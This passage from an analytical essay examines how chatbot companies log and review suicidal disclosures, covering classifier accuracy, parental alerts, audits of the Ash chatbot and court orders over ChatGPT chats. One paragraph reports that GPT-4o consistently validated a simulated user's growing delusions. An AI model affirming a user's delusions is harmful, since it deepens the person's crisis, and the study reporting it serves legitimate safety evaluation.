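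### Who would stop first

The average effect could be small even if the effect on a few groups is large. Suppose 5% of the people who disclose distress have a particular reason to fear a record, and half of them stop disclosing when a notice tells them they are logged. Total disclosures would fall by only 2.5%, which a company could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

Teenagers are the clearest case. In *Confidentiality in health care*, a survey of 1,295 US high school students, 58% had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents, and a quarter said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out. OpenAI's alerts for linked teenage accounts are meant to inform parents. The alerts may save some teenagers but lead others to use accounts their parents don't know about. Explaining the rules may help. *A Matter of Trust* cites research in which even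 brief conversations about confidentiality made adolescents more willing to raise sensitive subjects with mental health professionals.

Soldiers are the other group for whom there is direct evidence. They hold back because someone with power over them might see the record, and other people have similar reasons to keep quiet. A migrant may worry that immigration officials will obtain a chat. In a custody dispute, the other parent's lawyer could use a message about suicide, and a nurse or pilot could lose a licence. It would still be a mistake to apply the army's figures to any of these people. Ordinary users share the fear to some degree. In interviews by Kwesi and colleagues, 13 of 21 participants worried about employers, insurers or other outsiders getting their chats.

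Staying silent would be especially harmful for some of them. One participant, a transgender woman in a rural area, had no friends at the time and no therapist, and felt that her family didn't understand her problems. If a notice put her off using a chatbot, she might have nobody else to tell.

### An experiment that would settle it

A large chatbot company could test whether knowing about logging makes people disclose less by randomly assigning adult users to different rules for keeping chats and telling only some of them which rule applies. Every notice would have to be true, so the company would have to delete the chats it promised to delete.

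| Retention and review | Notice to users |
| --- | --- |
| Current rules | Nothing beyond the existing policy |
| Current rules | A plain statement of how long the company keeps chats and when staff may read them |
| Deletion within a day, no human review | Nothing beyond the existing policy |
| Deletion within a day, no human review | A plain statement that this is the rule |

Comparing the two groups under current rules would show the effect of telling people about existing practice, and comparing the two groups that receive notices would show how much a better rule matters to people who know about it. Everyone would still get helpline numbers and the other safeguards that work during a conversation. The notice should appear when someone starts an ordinary chat, well before any crisis, and again every few weeks in case people forget it.

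A classifier could score messages as they arrived and add to a count for each group without saving any text. If 0.15% of users disclosed suicidal planning or intent in a typical week, the company would need about a million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall, to 0.135%. The total of about 4 million people would be less than half a percent of ChatGPT's users. Detecting a 1% fall in a single week would take roughly 100 million people per group, so the company would have to run the trial for many weeks or accept that it might miss an effect that small.

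The count alone could be misleading, because people who read the notice might start describing their own distress as that of a character in a book, and the classifier would record a drop in disclosure. An outside university should therefore survey a random sample from each group, whether or not the software had flagged them. It would ask whether they had had suicidal thoughts, whether they had told the chatbot, and whether they had told a friend, a doctor, a helpline or another chatbot. The British military results are a reason to make the survey anonymous, with nothing attached to the answers except the person's group. If each group included 1,000 people who had had such thoughts, and about half of them had told the chatbot, the survey could detect a difference of around six percentage points between groups.

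Consent is the hardest part to design. Inviting people to a study about privacy would alert the users who are supposed to receive no extra notice. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues avoided this by hiding their interest in privacy until afterwards, but their students were not in danger. An independent ethics board would have to decide whether general consent to research was enough, and would need the power to stop the trial if one group appeared to be coming to harm. Teenagers would need a separate study because their notice would also have to cover alerts to parents.

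If fewer people in the notified group told the chatbot that they were suicidal, but more of them told a friend or a doctor, the company would lose some records and the users might be better off. If people held back from the chatbot and told no one else, the notice would have left them to cope alone, and current practice would do the same once users understood it. The group with the one-day rule would then show whether faster deletion makes people willing to disclose, or whether any mention of records deters them.

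## Whether keeping and reviewing records catches danger and improves the system

If logging makes even a few people hold back, the records have to do some good in return. A company can use them to notice that one person is in danger and step in, and also to find and fix faults in the chatbot for everyone. The two uses need different records, and the evidence for the first is much weaker.

### How often a flag is right

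Suppose ChatGPT used the classifier imagined earlier, which finds 90% of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users in a week, about 1,500 would show such signs. The classifier would produce 11,335 flags, and only about 12% of them would be correct. For all 900 million users, it would produce about 10 million flags a week.

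If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else, about 57% of its flags would be correct, and the total would fall to about 2 million flags a week. At five minutes a flag, OpenAI would need about 4,400 full-time reviewers, compared with about 21,000 at the earlier, higher false-alarm rate. In both cases, the classifier would miss 135,000 people a week. These error rates are assumptions.

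Measured error rates depend heavily on the test. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) compared a filter made by Verily, a health technology company, with public moderation tools from OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Language models wrote 1,800 of the test messages, half of them crises and half routine health questions. Another 794 came from an NVIDIA safety dataset. Two clinicians labelled every message. The last column of the table applies the results to a population in which 0.15% are real cases.

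| Tool | Test messages | Crises caught | Others wrongly flagged | Flags that would be right at 0.15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verily | Verily's | 99.0% | 0.8% | 16% |
| Verily | NVIDIA's | 98.2% | 14.1% | 1% |
| OpenAI | Verily's | 41.9% | 0.1% | 39% |
| OpenAI | NVIDIA's | 88.2% | 10.1% | 1% |
| NVIDIA | Verily's | 75.9% | 24.4% | 0.5% |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA's | 90.7% | 11.4% | 1% |

Verily's and OpenAI's tools raised far more false flags on the second set. The harmless messages in the first set were about things like appointments and insurance bills, which are easy to tell from a crisis. Those in the second came from a collection about suicide and self-harm, so they are probably closer to what a novelist or a nurse might type. Most ChatGPT messages have nothing to do with suicide or self-harm, so the tools' performance in real use may fall between their results on the two sets.

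The 39% is uncertain because it is based on a single wrong flag among 900 harmless messages. The true error rate on harmless messages could be as high as 0.6%, in which case fewer than one flag in ten would be right. OpenAI may use better classifiers inside ChatGPT than the one it gives developers. Eight of the paper's nine authors work for Verily and own shares in it, which is a reason to be cautious about the scores reported for Verily's own filter.

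These rates are per message, and people send many messages. If a tool wrongly flags 0.8% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has about a one-in-three chance of being flagged at least once.

### Second checks and repeated flags

A second check makes flags much more reliable. If it passed 90% of the real cases and only 5% of the mistakes, the 11,335 flags per million users in the first example would shrink to about 1,700, and 71% of those would be right, but another 135 people would be missed. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. A fast filter flags anything that might be relevant, then a slower language model checks what the filter caught. Both can work during the conversation, so neither needs an archive.

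Stored scores may also make flags more accurate. Suppose the company acts only when the first classifier flags someone two weeks in a row, and the same 1,500 people show signs in both weeks. If the classifier's mistakes were independent, about 92% of the double flags would be right. They won't be independent, because a novelist who triggers a false flag this week will probably be working on the same book next week. Waiting for a second flag would also miss people whose crisis is new. Still, accuracy would probably improve somewhat, and the company would need to keep only a yes-or-no marker from the earlier week.

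How accurate a flag has to be depends on what it triggers. A classifier whose flags are right 12% of the time is good enough to display a helpline number, because a novelist flagged by mistake can ignore it. Texting someone's mother would require another check first.

### Recognising words and predicting deaths

Even a correct flag shows only that someone has written about suicide, and most people who do so will not die by it. If ChatGPT's 900 million users die by suicide at about the worldwide rate, roughly 9 per 100,000 a year, about 1,600 of them die that way each week. Even if all 1,600 had written explicitly about suicide that week, they would make up roughly one in 850 of the users who did.

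Professionals find such predictions hard too. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians detected psychiatric crises only slightly better than chance. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

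That figure shows that a judgement of low risk offers little reassurance. It doesn't show that assessments are useless, because it leaves out everyone who survived, including anyone whom staff judged to be in danger and then helped. The staff who made these judgements could also talk to the patient, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI has only the text.

Some people in danger will never write anything that a classifier could detect. Platformer cites a figure from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US charity, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Many of them presumably never told a chatbot about those thoughts.

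A company should reply carefully to anyone who writes that they want to die, whatever their predicted risk of suicide. To justify acting against a person's wishes, it needs much more accurate predictions than classifiers or clinicians appear able to make.

### Reviewers who cannot keep up

Human review is supposed to correct the classifiers' mistakes, but it can do so in time only if there are enough reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group with millions of ChatGPT messages to review that cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. A backlog largely defeats the purpose of intervention. A reviewer who opens Dana's message four days late can still learn how ChatGPT replied, but it is too late to help Dana on the night the message was sent, and a stranger has still read it.

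OpenAI aims to review trusted-contact alerts in under an hour. That may be achievable because the queue only includes alerts about people who have named a contact. At the error rates assumed above, extending the service to everyone would mean reviewing millions of flags a week, day and night, in dozens of languages.

Reviewers' limited time is also a problem for much smaller services. In the Ash study, a language model searched 10,000 conversations from September 2025 for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and psychologists read the 276 that it had flagged but Ash's own classifier had not. This produced more false alarms than the psychologists could sustainably review, so Stamatis and colleagues raised the threshold for sending them a conversation from the next 10,000, which left 68 to read.

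Reviewers also need a question they can answer consistently. The psychologists in the Ash study agreed in 97% of cases on whether a conversation involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm and whether the user had received crisis resources. Peart and colleagues cite another study, in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some put safety first and others gave more weight to keeping the person engaged or to cultural context. Two reviewers at OpenAI could easily disagree about whether Dana's sister should get an alert. A second opinion would help, but it would double the work and the number of strangers who read the chat.

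### Alerts that did not reach parents

OpenAI's alerts to parents are among the few interventions that outsiders have tried to test. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, described earlier, more than a dozen new teenage accounts triggered no alerts, but some accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did trigger them.

A dozen accounts is enough to detect a large failure. If the system alerted parents in half of such cases, the chance of 12 misses in a row would be about 1 in 4,000. That calculation assumes the tests were independent and that every link between parent and teenager was active. OpenAI disputes that the links were active. OpenAI could settle the disagreement by publishing when each link started working and how the software scored the messages.

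The pattern would make sense if OpenAI had tuned the system to avoid false alarms. Waiting for several weeks of flags makes each alert more likely to be right, as in the example of the double flags, but it fails a teenager whose first message about suicide is urgent. The Institute's results do not show whether OpenAI did this deliberately.

Parents may rely on the alerts without knowing about this. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that parents who took OpenAI's announcements at face value would believe the chatbot "will tell you if your kid is in trouble". Torney added that ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in August 2026, behaved much like the previous version. The Institute rated it an "unacceptable risk", and *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic,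 2026) reports failures in five key areas.

An alert that fails to arrive can do harm if a parent takes the silence to mean that their teenager is safe. Such failures also weaken the case for storing the scores used to trigger alerts. A company that keeps weeks of a teenager's self-harm scores to warn a parent should be able to show how often the warning arrives.

### What 20,000 real conversations revealed

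The Ash study offers better evidence for the other use of records, finding and fixing faults. Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had opted in to research, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model assessed each conversation four times. Psychologists then checked every conversation in which the model flagged signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that Ash's safety classifier had missed.

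| | September | December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge's runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The classifier had therefore missed 80 real cases. If all 456 conversations it flagged were also real cases, it missed about 15% of the total, and the share would be higher if some of the 456 were false alarms. In 77 of the 80, however, the chatbot had detected the danger and pointed the user to help. Without the audit, Slingshot might not have known how often the chatbot caught cases that the classifier missed.

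One user had invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. A test writer probably would not have invented this code, but anyone who has read about it can now write tests that use similar ones.

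Stamatis and colleagues also ran Ash and several general-purpose models through four existing sets of simulated tests. On two of these, nearly every model scored close to 100%, so the scores could not show which was safer. The simulated results are only partly comparable with the real logs, because the researchers tested Ash's language model alone, with the classifier switched off. Those tests could not have exposed the classifier's misses, but a simulated test of the classifier might have found some of them.

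The three failures also show that a review's results depend on how it defines failure. All three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user used an ambiguous abbreviation at the very end. In another, the chatbot persuaded the user to contact someone but didn't give a helpline number until two sessions later. In the third, it calmed the user without naming any resources, and the user later left feedback saying that the urge to self-harm had gone. A rule requiring a phone number in every such conversation would count the third as a failure, even though the user thought it had helped.

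Ash's overall failure rate is less certain. Psychologists read another random sample of 600 conversations without seeing the software's decisions. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that failures probably affect no more than 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the sample involved any risk, and six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of more than 40% among such conversations. The larger audit makes a rate that high unlikely, but it relies on a language model to find the cases first.

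Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and they have not made the transcripts public, for good privacy reasons. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company's account of its own product. The users who opted in may also differ from those who refused. Still, the company had little reason to invent 80 misses by its own classifier, so the main finding is fairly credible. The finding resembles what happened at Grow Therapy, where clinicians who read a subset of conversations found two faults that the company then repaired.

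### Finding faults without private chats

Better simulated tests can find some of the same problems. Peart and colleagues worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. Each used the same everyday conversation, with requests such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and included five signs of distress, none of them alarming alone. The researchers either put all five signs in one message or spread them over the conversation, then compared the chatbot's reply at the same point with a standard the support workers had set.

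Across more than 7,400 conversations, four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, met the standard 26% to 59% of the time when the signs came together and only 3% to 6% of the time when they were spread out. Two Claude models met it 68% to 97% of the time when the signs came together and 59% to 87% when they were spread out. These differences are much larger than those in the older tests. The researchers found them without using anyone's private messages, by drawing on the support workers' experience of how people disclose distress.

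However, the scripted user, unlike Allan Brooks, never reacts to what the chatbot says, so the method cannot reproduce a spiral in which each side encourages the other. The study also can't show why Claude did better, and Anthropic's storage rules are not an obvious reason.

Peart and colleagues describe another study, in which researchers inserted statements about suicide at different points in transcripts of real psychotherapy, then checked how models replied. A company could do the same with a few donated chats, which would have the length and disorder of real conversations. It would not have to wait for a real crisis, and it could reuse the chats for years if the donors agreed.

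### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's own improvements may show the benefits of reviewing records at scale. Platformer reported that in October 2025 OpenAI revised both ChatGPT's model and the specification that guides its answers. According to Peart and colleagues, the company had consulted 170 mental health experts, and compliance with its rules on delusion, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93% in internal tests, though OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests.

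Outside tests support the claim that newer models are safer, at least in simulations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an MIT lab found GPT-5 significantly better than its predecessor in simulated mental health crises. The lab had earlier worked with OpenAI on a study of heavy users. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes tests by Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher in New York, with a simulated user who became steadily more delusional. GPT-4o consistently validated the delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe and became safer as the conversation went on.

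The May 2026 update introduced safety summaries, short notes that a model writes for use in later chats. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. If Dana wrote about suicide on Monday and asked an innocent-sounding question about medicines in a new chat on Thursday, a note could help ChatGPT connect the two.

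OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists about how long the model should consider earlier context, so it presumably has a figure for how long it keeps the notes. It has not published that figure, although doing so would reveal little.

| OpenAI's internal test | Improvement in safe replies |
| --- | --- |
| Suicide and self-harm, one long conversation | 50% |
| Harm to others, one long conversation | 16% |
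| Suicide and self-harm, several conversations | 39% |
| Harm to others, several conversations | 52% |

These percentages lack a baseline. If they are relative gains, a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. OpenAI also designed the test conversations to be difficult, so the numbers do not show how often ChatGPT replies safely in ordinary use.

Peart and colleagues' results for GPT-5.5 suggest that there is still plenty of room for improvement. OpenAI measured its gains across conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI focused on acute danger, while the support workers' scenarios used signs that fell short of a crisis.

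### When the note is wrong

In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that nearly every summary had a small flaw, or that five in six were perfect and the sixth got the lowest possible score. OpenAI did not publish the distribution of scores, which matters more here than the average.

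A mistake in a note can last longer than a mistake in a reply. If ChatGPT misreads a novelist's message, the novelist can correct it in the next line, but if a model records that the novelist has described a suicide plan, later chats may rely on that note. ChatGPT might then be oddly guarded about medicines or bridges for weeks, and the novelist might never learn why. OpenAI's announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct notes. A note can also miss real danger, for instance by wrongly recording that Dana was writing fiction.

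OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the summaries and without them. That is reassuring about the average user, but the summaries are meant for rare situations, so the comparison could miss even serious problems for the few people whose summaries are wrong. OpenAI could test this by giving ChatGPT false summaries about simulated users and measuring how quickly it stops relying on them when the users explain their actual situation.

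A two-line note exposes much less private information than the chat behind it, but checking the note's accuracy requires the chat. If OpenAI deletes the chat before anyone checks the note, nobody can correct the note against what Dana wrote. Letting Dana read the note would solve part of the problem, though someone in crisis might find it upsetting.

### How much of the gain needed stored chats

The model can already see the conversation it is in, so improvements within one long conversation need no archive. Improvements across conversations need the notes, but not the full transcripts once a model has written those notes. OpenAI has not compared the notes with something smaller, such as a marker showing that a helpline number appeared last week. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the 39% came from the details in the notes.

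OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists several other safeguards that also work in real time, including a router for sensitive conversations and classifiers that assess text, images and audio.

Building the safeguards is different, because someone has to know what real crises look like before writing good tests. OpenAI has not disclosed how much it relied on users' chats to learn this. Ash's makers say they trained its classifier on real usage data instead of invented examples. OpenAI also uses AI judges to review millions of conversations and quote evidence of what went wrong. It reports that some of the faults they found appeared to be imperceptible to users. An invented example is unlikely to contain a fault that nobody has noticed yet, so this is a good argument for examining at least some real chats. It does not settle how long to keep them, since a judge can review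 a conversation the day it ends.

The Ash study gives a rough idea of how much history a reviewer needs. To understand the three failures, the psychologists read neighbouring sessions, which showed that one user had received crisis resources seven days before and again three days after. They therefore needed a few linked conversations spanning about ten days. ChatGPT and Claude normally keep a deleted chat for 30 days, which is long enough for this kind of review, although a reviewer would need a longer history to recognise a slow spiral like Brooks's.

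Measuring how common a problem is takes even less data. To estimate a rate of 0.15% to within a tenth of its value, a company would need to sample about 256,000 users, or 0.03% of ChatGPT's total, if its classifier made no mistakes. Software could score these users' chats and then delete the chats.

Such a sample would be less useful if the classifier later changed, because a falling rate might then reflect the new software instead of fewer crises. Running the old and new classifiers side by side for a few weeks would distinguish between these explanations without a permanent archive.

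Outsiders cannot yet check any of these measurements. OpenAI appointed a council of eight experts to advise it on well-being, but the Pulitzer Center reports that the council's members do not know how the company arrived at its figure for psychosis and mania. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral researcher, makes a similar complaint about AI companies' usage reports in general. Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing sets of conversations that people agreed to share. It gives researchers independent data to study, but it can't show what a company's safety team knew.

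A company that finds a fault may also not fix it. After the earlier MIT study of heavy users, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT remind people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some of the researchers' colleagues considered the study too small and loosely designed, and that the company did not pursue the idea until months later, when reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

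### Whether people were better off

None of these studies measured whether keeping or reviewing records left people better off. Stamatis and colleagues checked whether a crisis number appeared, and acknowledge that they did not study clinical benefit. Nelson and colleagues scored test messages. OpenAI and Peart's team scored replies to simulated users. A better reply probably helps, but none of these studies followed up with people to find out.

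In a British poll that Peart and colleagues cite, 66% of people who had used a chatbot for their mental health found it beneficial, and 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. But 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These answers cannot show whether any safety log made a difference.

A company could test whether a new alert helps by introducing it for some randomly chosen users before others. Deaths would be too rare to be a practical measure. At 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, the trial would have to follow about 17 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall. A trial limited to people who had disclosed suicidal thoughts could be much smaller, but the company would still have to collect names to match accounts to death records, and this would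 create an especially sensitive new dataset.

An easier way to learn whether alerts help would be to ask the people involved. A week after an alert, the company could ask the user and the person who received it whether they had talked, whether the alert was right and whether either of them regretted it. Some people in the most danger would not answer, but a few thousand replies would still show how often the person alerted had been able to help.

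## Courts, police and the proposal for an AI privilege

People would answer questions about an alert more freely if the company promised to keep their answers private. A company can promise that its own staff will do so, but a court can override that promise. The best-documented example is a copyright lawsuit unrelated to mental health.

### The order to keep deleted chats

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for using its articles to train ChatGPT, and other publishers brought similar suits. In the discovery stage before a US trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve such evidence under a legal hold.

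The publishers wanted to find chats in which ChatGPT had repeated their articles, and in January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was still deleting chats. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had deleted. By May OpenAI had not told her whether it would. On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to keep all chats it would otherwise delete, including any that privacy laws required it to erase.

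OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it already had tens of billions of chats, so the deleted ones would add little. Wang refused and repeated a hypothetical she had raised in January, in which a user finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats. If such users delete more than others do, the remaining chats will understate the copying. Sidney Stein, the district judge overseeing the case, upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called Wang's scenario a "permissible inference" about some users.

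The inference is reasonable, but the order also covered people who had deleted chats for other reasons, such as to keep a spouse from reading about their suicidal thoughts. OpenAI objected in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that keeping such chats indefinitely broke its commitments to its users. Wang answered that nobody would make the chats public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

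OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025. In October the company said it would still store some data from April to September, though nothing from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It said only a small, audited legal and security team could open the data, and only to meet legal obligations. If an American deleted a chat about suicide in June 2025, OpenAI may therefore have kept a copy long after the usual 30 days.

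The order did not apply to ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions. It also did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. Ordinary users had the weakest protection, and they are also the most likely to write about their private lives.

### Twenty million conversations

A legal hold only preserves evidence, so to read the chats, the publishers needed OpenAI to hand them over in discovery. The publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They expected to receive all 20 million, but OpenAI maintained that it had only ever agreed to search the sample and hand over the relevant conversations. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, with identifying details removed.

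OpenAI appealed to Stein. In its November objection, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the publishers themselves expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations to involve their articles. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. The rest belonged to people who were not part of the lawsuit and had no chance to object. OpenAI relied on a 2010 appeals court ruling, *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, which overturned an order to hand over thousands of wiretapped calls without first picking out the relevant ones.

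OpenAI also cited a 2021 case about Noom, a weight-loss app, that is closer to distress disclosures. The plaintiffs wanted the chats of about 2,500 users, who had discussed anxieties about food and stresses in their lives. The judge ordered the parties to search for relevant chats and refused to let the plaintiffs see the rest.

In a second brief in December, OpenAI (2025) argued that an intimate conversation remains intimate after someone removes the names. It added that Wang had let the Times withhold its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models, which the newspaper said were protected as journalists' work. OpenAI proposed searching the sample for the publishers' text and using classifiers to measure what people did in the other conversations, so that no outsider would have to read them.

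The publishers replied that de-identification dealt with the privacy problem. They also pointed to a music copyright case in which Anthropic had handed over 5 million of its users' exchanges. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had volunteered them, so the judge in that case never had to weigh the users' privacy.

Stein ruled for the publishers on January 5, 2026. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), the unrelated chats mattered because OpenAI claims fair use, a defence that depends partly on whether ChatGPT takes business from newspapers. The publishers' experts needed to see how people ordinarily use ChatGPT to judge whether it does. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists three protections that Stein considered adequate: the limit of 20 million logs, their de-identification, and a court order restricting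 who could see the evidence.

He also rejected the comparison with wiretaps. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* quotes him as saying that users "voluntarily disclosed" their chats to OpenAI, which made their privacy interests weaker than those of people whose calls someone had secretly recorded. The distinction is fair, but the law can still protect voluntary disclosures, as it does when people talk to their therapists.

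Neither side addressed how much of the sample was about suicide. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. If the same share of the sampled conversations contained such signs, the publishers received about 10,000 of them, far more than the 200 to 1,200 conversations they expected to involve their articles. This is a rough guess, since the sample is older than the estimate and the estimate counts messages rather than conversations.

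The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. It was drawn from tens of billions of chats, so the chance that it included any particular one was probably 1 in 1,000 or less. But for someone with 500 saved chats, the chance that it included at least one could have been as high as 39%.

### Redaction and deletion as misconduct

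OpenAI handed over a first version in December 2025, while its appeal was still pending. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves, complain that OpenAI had blacked out more than 19 billion items. Wang put this at over a thousand per chat and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. Removing more of the text protects users better, but removing too much makes the evidence worthless.

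The News Plaintiffs want the judge to punish OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI had a separate set of 78 million de-identified chats while telling the court how hard it would be to prepare 20 million. They also allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, including about a million that the plaintiffs had picked for the sample. If the second allegation is true, the plaintiffs are asking the court to treat some deletions that users had requested as misconduct.

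These are one side's accusations, and Stein had not found them to be true when the motion was filed. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* maintains that the company complied with the order to produce the chats, and that access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing anything not directly relevant. In November 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the parties were still waiting for Stein to decide whether the case needs a trial.

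OpenAI's 30-day deletion rule has always had an exception for legal duties, but users cannot know when a judge will invoke it or what the dispute will be about.

### Warrants and government requests

Police usually need a search warrant to read someone's chats, and to get one they must convince a judge that the search will probably turn up evidence of a crime. They can then search the person's own devices or serve the warrant on the AI company. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) gives an example of each. In *United States v. Heppner*, investigators found the defendant's conversations with Claude on his computer. In *United States v. Kim*, prosecutors were in June 2026 defending a warrant that required OpenAI to hand over the defendant's ChatGPT prompts.

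OpenAI reported 146 government requests for content for the first half of 2026, or about one for every 6 million weekly users. One request may cover many chats, but the requests would have had to average about 137,000 chats each to match the single order in the copyright case. Even so, police access is more dangerous for the individual, because the police know whose chats they are reading.

OpenAI's 28 emergency requests are more relevant to someone like Dana. US law generally allows an online service to give the authorities a user's messages without a warrant if it believes in good faith that someone, including the user, is in danger of death or serious injury. Police looking for a missing man who may be suicidal could ask for his chats on this basis, even though OpenAI does not volunteer self-harm cases to them. The total alone does not show how many of the 28 requests concerned a user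 at risk of suicide.

State attorneys general can also demand records from companies they investigate. They usually do this with a subpoena, an order to supply evidence or testify that does not normally require a judge's approval beforehand. In an investigation into how a chatbot treats suicidal users, they might reasonably demand transcripts, classifier scores and reviewers' decisions, which describe users even though the company is the target.

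### Divorces, dismissals and deaths

Most people are more likely to face a divorce or a dispute with an employer than a criminal investigation. In a custody case, the other parent's lawyer could ask Dana in discovery for any messages about suicide, without going to OpenAI. Dana would have to search for them and hand them over if they were relevant. If Dana deleted them after the request, that could be destruction of evidence.

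A worker who sues for emotional distress after losing a job runs a similar risk. The claim makes the worker's mental health part of the dispute, and the employer can look for other causes of the distress. Courts may then order the worker to disclose even conversations with a therapist.

Getting the text from the company is harder. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prevents email providers from giving message contents to private litigants who send a subpoena. It isn't clear whether a conversation with software gets the same protection. The publishers did not face this obstacle in the same way because OpenAI was the defendant.

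Families who want to read a dead relative's chats face a different problem. Most US states have adopted versions of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a model law on dead people's online accounts. Under the model, an executor can read the dead person's messages only if that person consented, for example in a will, but can get other files more easily by default. Legislators wrote these rules for email and photographs, and a chat with ChatGPT could arguably count as either messages or other files.

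A family that sues the company can use discovery instead, as the publishers did. It can ask for the transcript, and for the scores and any record of human review, which it would not find on a laptop. But the company can also use the transcript in its defence, as OpenAI has done against Adam Raine's parents. Parents who sue over a child's death can expect the company's lawyers to read everything the child told the chatbot.

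Timing matters most if the person deleted the chats. The Times sent OpenAI a letter about preserving evidence less than a month after suing. A bereaved family could send one before suing, and that would normally put the company on notice. But the family would have to send it within about 30 days of the deletion, often before knowing that a chatbot was involved. Some families of people who died in the summer of 2025 may be in a better position because their relatives' deleted chats were preserved for the newspapers' lawsuit, though a court would have to decide whether the families could see them.

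### The therapist's privilege

A legal privilege could also stop courts from using the records. The closest existing model comes from *Jaffee v. Redmond*, a 1996 US Supreme Court decision. In 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed Ricky Allen. His family sued her and asked for the notes of about 50 counselling sessions she had attended afterwards with a licensed social worker. Redmond and the social worker refused to supply them. The trial judge told the jury it could assume the notes were unfavourable to Redmond, and the jury awarded the family $545,000.

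The Supreme Court ruled that the conversations were privileged and agreed with an appeals court that the verdict could not stand. It reasoned that therapy works only if patients trust that their words will stay private, and noted that almost every state already recognised a similar privilege. It also thought that the courts would lose little evidence, because without a privilege people like Redmond would not have said anything damaging to a therapist.

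The justices refused to let judges weigh the patient's privacy against the need for evidence in each case. They reasoned that a patient has to decide whether to speak long before any trial, and can't do so if the protection depends on what a judge later thinks. They suggested an exception for cases where a therapist could prevent serious harm to the patient or someone else only by disclosing what the patient had said.

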